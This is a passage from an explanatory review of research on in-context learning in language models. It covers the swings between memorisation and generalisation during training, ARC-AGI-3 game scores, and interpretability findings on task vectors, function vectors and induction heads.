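| Flipped labels | Good reviews labelled "negative" | The usual label | The reversed label |
| Repeated answers | Equations that all have the solution 83, then one that does not | 83 | The actual solution |
| Surprising facts | Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
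| Intuition | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | The ball costs $0.10 | The ball costs $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 100 minor facts about a historical figure, then questions about that person | None set in advance | Answers that require identifying the person |

Both model families switched back and forth on these tests. After about 2 trillion training tokens, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler from the minor facts about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

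Wen and colleagues ruled out general noise in the evaluation as the cause of the swings, because accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training. They also ruled out the scoring method. Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make a small change in probability look like a jump, but the difference between the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer swung as well.

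A third possibility was that single training steps change the weights sharply, so checkpoints differ depending on when they were saved. The researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step, and the probabilities barely moved, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. These checks rule out step-to-step jitter, but they do not identify what changed over the many steps between two checkpoints.

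The flipped-label test is a more direct test of whether models can learn new tasks than "answer+1". In "answer+1", counting upwards and doing the arithmetic both fit every example, so the prompt does not determine which rule is right. The correct rule is also the more familiar one, since the model learned arithmetic in training. In the flipped-label test, only the reversed rule fits the examples. OLMo3 and Apertus switched on this test too.

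### Scale and the capacity hypothesis

Larger models gave the correct answer more often. On IMDB film reviews with flipped labels, the small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. But a larger model uses more computation per training token. When Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

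The models do not seem to have a single mechanism that controls performance on all tasks. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was near zero. Correlations were higher in larger models, and strong between paraphrased versions of the same dataset.

Wen and colleagues propose that the cause is limited capacity. Circuits that generalise would compete for this capacity with shallow circuits that formed early in training, and the most recent training data would determine which circuits prevail. To test the role of the data, they continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections from its original training data. Its "answer+1" accuracy kept fluctuating when the selection was random. The other two selections consisted of data that had favoured either pattern-matching or generalisation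 in the original run, and accuracy settled in the direction each had favoured.

This preliminary experiment supports the claim about data but does not test the claim about capacity. Unlike Gibson and colleagues, who studied a small transformer, the researchers did not locate the competing circuits. The data's role is puzzling because the developers shuffled the training data at random, so any two stretches should be much alike. The pattern also differs from transience in small networks, which usually generalise once and then memorise, whereas OLMo3 went back and forth between the two after trillions of tokens.

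The results of Wen and colleagues do not clearly support the idea that simpler solutions generalise better, which is central to the accounts of Wurgaft and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of complexity from the models' activations and gradients. Even at the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with generalisation were between 0.35 and 0.56, and a random baseline reached 0.4. However, they used neither of the measures from those two accounts.

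The swings can affect a model's later abilities. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and trained both further on mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

### Images that contradict expectations

A similar conflict arises in models that take images as well as text. When asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, such a model often answers "2". It may be unable to count the legs, or its knowledge of peacocks may override what the image shows. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used examples in the prompt to tell these explanations apart. If examples such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5" correct the error, the model could already count.

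The tests covered counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL rose by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary images. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen equally on both kinds of image.

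The researchers confirmed by intervention that expectations cause some of the errors. They identified the parts of the image that the model represented as, say, "peacock" and blocked them while it produced its answer. With no examples in the prompt, this raised the counting accuracy of another model, Gemma-4 31B, from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen parts helped less.

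The examples did not reliably improve a weak ability. On counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task with no misleading expectations, they raised accuracy at some numbers and lowered it at others, such as 10 and 15. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples select an ability the model already has. That fits the retrieval view, but the failure on plain shapes is weak evidence about whether the model can infer a new task, because it may have correctly identified the task as counting and been unable to count accurately.

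### Rules over arbitrary symbols

Testing whether a model can learn tasks beyond its training requires rules that it cannot simply recall. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, using as little natural language as possible in the inputs. Each model made 1.89 million predictions from prompts containing up to 100 examples, with or without a description of the task. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

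The table gives the highest average across models and the highest score of any one model. Where de Wynter also tested a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, the table includes the best of these conventional methods for comparison.

| Task | Average across models | Best model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Check a path that should visit every point of a graph once | 89% | 93% | – |
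| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Check moves that should join two parts of a maze path | 77% | 83% | – |
| Check the result of operations on a stack | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Check a full route through a maze | 63% | 70% | – |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 20% | – |

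Guessing gives about 50% on every task except the last. The comparison favours the conventional methods, because they learned from 2,000 examples while the models saw at most 100.

Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests include. With that many, replacing the task description with random words made little difference, so the models must have relied on the examples. On the maze-joining task, when prompts had examples but no description, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Much of the initial failure was due to formatting, because answers in the wrong form counted as errors.

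De Wynter also tested inputs increasingly unlike the examples, such as mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell with every type of standard prompt, and about three times as steeply when the prompt made the model write out its steps. That difference varied widely between models and tasks, and was hard to see once de Wynter separated formatting failures from wrong answers. It is therefore weak evidence that written reasoning makes learning more fragile.

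De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. That fairly describes these four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The study excluded models trained to reason before answering, which de Wynter expected to do better. Several of the tasks are also textbook computer science problems, so a model might recognise the task even when its symbols are new.

### A model that has read only DNA

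Another way to limit what a model could recognise is to test one that was never trained on human language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, which learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, alongside Qwen3 language models. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. One rule flips every bit, so 01011100 becomes 10100011. For Evo2, each prompt represented 0 and 1 by two random DNA letters, such as A and C, so this example would read ACACCCAA followed by CACAAACC. Qwen3's prompts used random digits instead.

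In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of new strings exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model got about 35%. Always giving the most common output in the prompt did worse and did not improve with more examples, so the models had learned something about how outputs depend on inputs.

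These results do not show that Evo2 is the better learner. The largest Qwen3 model copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time, but Qwen3 copies easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. A low score can therefore reflect an unfamiliar format. Models also sometimes encode a new structure internally but fail to use it. The scores on individual rules are imprecise too, because each comes from eight trials.

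Breslow and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models learned the rules from the prompt, since the rules have no meaning that a model could retrieve. Training still affected which rules the models learned easily. Evo2 was good at copying and at changing individual letters, but worse than Qwen3 at shifting a string by one place. The researchers suggest this is because such shifts are rare in DNA, where they can ruin a whole protein.

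### New games and written reasoning

The most demanding current tests let models reason at length. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

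Scores on the foundation's semi-private games rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard test | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard test | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Only notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when long | 99.9% |

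Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in December with its earlier reasoning preserved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned its observations into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

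*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness clearly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6, also from keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. But these settings change how much of the model's own experience with the game stays in its context, where in-context learning happens, and leave its weights unchanged. Longer reasoning also raised GPT-6 Astra's score under the standard test, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum.

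Smaller open models can learn games in the same way. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that tries a few actions at a time and writes confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses to files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

A model that could only select a game from its training data could not achieve these scores. The games may not be entirely new, however. The format has been public since March 2026, so developers could have trained later models on similar games. The rules may also combine ideas the models have already learned, as in the recombination that Tong and colleagues describe. In addition, the models have learned in training a general procedure of forming a hypothesis, testing it and recording the result. Applying that procedure to an unfamiliar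 game is learning a new task in context, but this learning takes thousands of written words and many actions. The scores do not measure how much of a game's rules the same models could infer in a single pass.

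## What happens inside language models given examples

In 2023, two groups found that for many simple tasks, a single vector can capture what a language model infers from the examples in its prompt. Inserting that vector into the model makes it perform the task on a prompt without examples.

### Extracting a task as a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". To separate working out the rule from applying it to "Corn", they ran the model on the same examples with "Plum" as the last word and saved the hidden state at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. Because the saved state came from a prompt without "Corn", it could carry the rule but not the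 answer for "Corn".

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" reports tests of 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. In each test, a vector of activations was copied from a model processing examples of a task and patched into the same model processing a new query without examples. The patched models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, while unpatched models given only the query reached 10 to 20% accuracy. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When those examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from examples of picking the first, the model produced the first item 78% of the time.

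Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads in four steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task, run the model on these prompts, and replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
3. Measure how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer, and average this over all tasks.
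4. Select the heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs for the task.

The sum is a function vector, a task vector built from a few selected heads. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it came from 10 of the 448 heads. The researchers added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

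| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | None, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began "The word 'x', means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55%.

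A function vector triggers a task but does not perform it. Its effect dropped sharply when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that the intermediate layers carry out the task. The antonyms must come from the model's weights, as the retrieval view would predict. But the tasks tested appear in any large language model's training data, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a model would handle an unfamiliar one.

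### Whether a vector means that the task was stored

A vector that triggers a task could be a label for a stored task or a summary of the examples, like the task vectors in Gibson and colleagues' minimal network.

Research on how language models form task vectors has not settled whether these vectors are labels or summaries. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows through Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. They found that the lower layers first represent each example in the context of earlier ones, and the model then combines these representations. This process could produce either a label or a summary, since the task recognition head in a memorising network also averages over the prompt.

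Not every task that a model can do from examples yields a usable vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared two tasks, finding the negating word in a sentence and marking the part of the sentence that it negates. They tested only sentences that the models had handled correctly with ten examples. Vectors recovered up to about 90% of this performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on the first task, but between 0 and 50% on the second. The gap may be partly because two of the three answer formats for the second task required several words. Either way, the models had used something from the examples that a single vector did not carry.

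Results also depend on where in the model researchers take the signal. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 34 relations, such as country to capital, in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 66% with proper examples and 40% with corrupted ones. Patching 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from a run with proper examples into one with corrupted examples raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 79% of the gap. Patching all the other dimensions had no effect.

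This is strong evidence that the 73 dimensions carry the information the model needs, but they may carry the answer as well as the task. Tang and colleagues patched layer 30 of 32, used the same item in both runs, and chose the dimensions by how closely they varied with the target outputs. By that layer, the state could already contain the answer, "Paris". Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different final word. Tang and colleagues also warn that patching a subspace can steer a model without identifying the subspace it normally uses.

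### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) argues that copying explains only a fraction of what models do with examples. It points to a list of countries and capitals, which copying cannot complete if the right capital has not yet appeared.

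Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention pattern in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on the replacement test of Todd and colleagues. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the others, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the top heads on one score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

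This correlation affected the ablation results. Ablating the top heads of either kind lowered accuracy on 19 tasks, though ablating function-vector heads lowered it more. The researchers then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. Most of the apparent contribution of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

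The result changed under Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement in predictions between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

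The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for choosing and testing heads, but heads chosen for their effect on one set of tasks are still likely to matter on similar ones. The experiment is good evidence that larger models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, but weaker evidence about how the other heads perform them.

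The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the more complex function-vector mechanism to form. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, but that would not easily explain why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores is so harmful.

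### Patterns made of random tokens

A model that succeeds at a familiar task may have seen similar text before. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore built four of the six tasks in *Illusion or Algorithm?* from random tokens, in sequences unlikely to appear in any training text. The fifth task was word translation, and the sixth required models to override a fact: if Canada and Germany switched capitals, and Canada's is now Berlin, what is Germany's? The team tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and four Llama models.

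The largest Pythia model did well on the easy versions of the random-token tasks and much worse on harder ones:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | Exact repeat: 99.9% | Ten random tokens inserted each time: 70.7% |
| Give the label that goes with a word in a list | No other words: 99.4% | Ten distracting words: 66.9% |
| Copy the word at a fixed place in a list of four | Last place: 90.1% | Second place: 22.4% |

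Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights continued exact repeats at least 93% of the time, which rules out recall of particular texts. The score for the second place in a list is a clear failure, since picking one of the four words at random would score 25%.

Models were also less accurate on exact repeats when the tokens were rarer, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest Pythia model. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its place in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. The result counts against the claim that an induction head's rule works equally well for any tokens. However, a general matching rule could also fail on rare tokens, because a model has seen them less often and so represents them less precisely.

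The difference between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then stayed about the same, whatever the model's size. Niu and colleagues conclude that further scaling is unlikely to remove such limits. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 93.7% on repeats with ten inserted tokens, far above the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. But the second and third places in a list remained hard for the Llama models too.

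The researchers analysed the matrix that the largest Pythia model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. They split this matrix into 5,120 perpendicular directions using singular value decomposition, a standard method. They then measured how strongly each direction supported the correct answer on its own at many points in training.

The strongest single direction peaked at about 1,000 training steps. The number of directions above a fixed threshold peaked at about 20,000 steps and then fell to a stable level. All six tasks followed this pattern, although accuracy rose abruptly for copying, gradually for translation and erratically for the switched capitals. Niu and colleagues suggest that the model's use of these directions is connected to how well it generalises, because the two change at similar times, but they did not test this by intervening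 on the directions. The directions also belong to the step that produces the answer, so they reveal little about how earlier layers work out the rule.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm. By memorisation they mean relying on training data that contained the same text or text with similar word statistics. A memorising predictor can also recognise known tasks in new text. Continuing a random sequence is one such task, because repetition is common in ordinary writing, even if the particular sequence is new. The experiment therefore shows that models don't just recall texts, but they could still be retrieving tasks learned in training.

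### A map that models build but barely use

A model may also represent something new from its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues placed unrelated words in a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid and prompted models with the words along a random walk through it. Each word was a neighbour of the one before, but the prompt never described the grid. Other prompts used words arranged in a line.

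The researchers tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B, with 4 to 27 billion weights. As the walk grew longer, the models' internal vectors for the words came to reflect the grid, with words from neighbouring places closer together. Park and others had found the same in 2025. Since the words were assigned to places at random, the models could not have learned this map in training.

In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next step in a walk. They did so reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The map was about equally accurate in both cases.

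The second experiment followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "give the word two places below". If "wing" was two places below "city", the answer for "city" was "wing". Most prompts had ten examples, and the models then had to apply the rule to another word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, for both one-step and two-step rules, and was generally lower elsewhere.

Even 40% accuracy may reflect little use of the map, because guessing would be right about a third of the time under either rule. For the one-step rule, a model could choose at random among a word's neighbours in the walk. For the two-step rule, the prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model could guess among the remaining three.

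The models could learn the rules. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates outright, some scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. The researchers also found that the same words' vectors encoded the map less accurately in the rule examples than in the walk. They call a representation "inert" when it can be decoded but does not affect the model's response to the prompt.

Researchers also dispute whether models use the map even to continue a walk. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that induction heads are enough to continue one, since any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid next step. It also reports that ablating the heads in these circuits substantially lowers performance. This would explain the first experiment too, because once formatting tokens follow the walk, its last word is no longer the current token. *Belief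 or Circuitry?* (2026) argues that induction heads are not the whole explanation. In its tests with competing graphs, the way models gathered evidence depended on the graph's structure, whereas induction heads should count transitions the same way for every graph.

Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which could reason in writing before they answered. Some did fairly well when the words were in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid, so they too could learn the rule. Telling the models the size of the grid and how the rule worked helped but did not make them fully accurate.

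These results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. In September 2026, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reported that language models can solve a task of this kind when the prompt includes a few demonstrations. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding solved examples without success, so the form of the demonstrations may matter. If a better prompt is enough, the models could already use such maps. GPT-6 Astra also scored near-perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games that month, so GPT-5's failure is a poor guide to what current models can do with written reasoning.

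### Predicting generalisation from circuits

If researchers could tell from a model's circuits whether it will generalise, they would not need to find tasks that are certain to be new. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, made such a prediction for image classifiers. They extracted the circuit that a network uses for each class, such as dogs, in several styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons. Their score is

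alignment = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

where each comparison is between two styles. A high score means that the network recognises dogs in much the same way in every style, and in a different way from horses. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58.

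These networks do not learn from examples in a prompt, and the method would need changes to apply to in-context learning. Using the same circuit on every training task would not be enough to predict success on unseen tasks, because a memorising network with a task recognition head also uses one circuit for all its training tasks.
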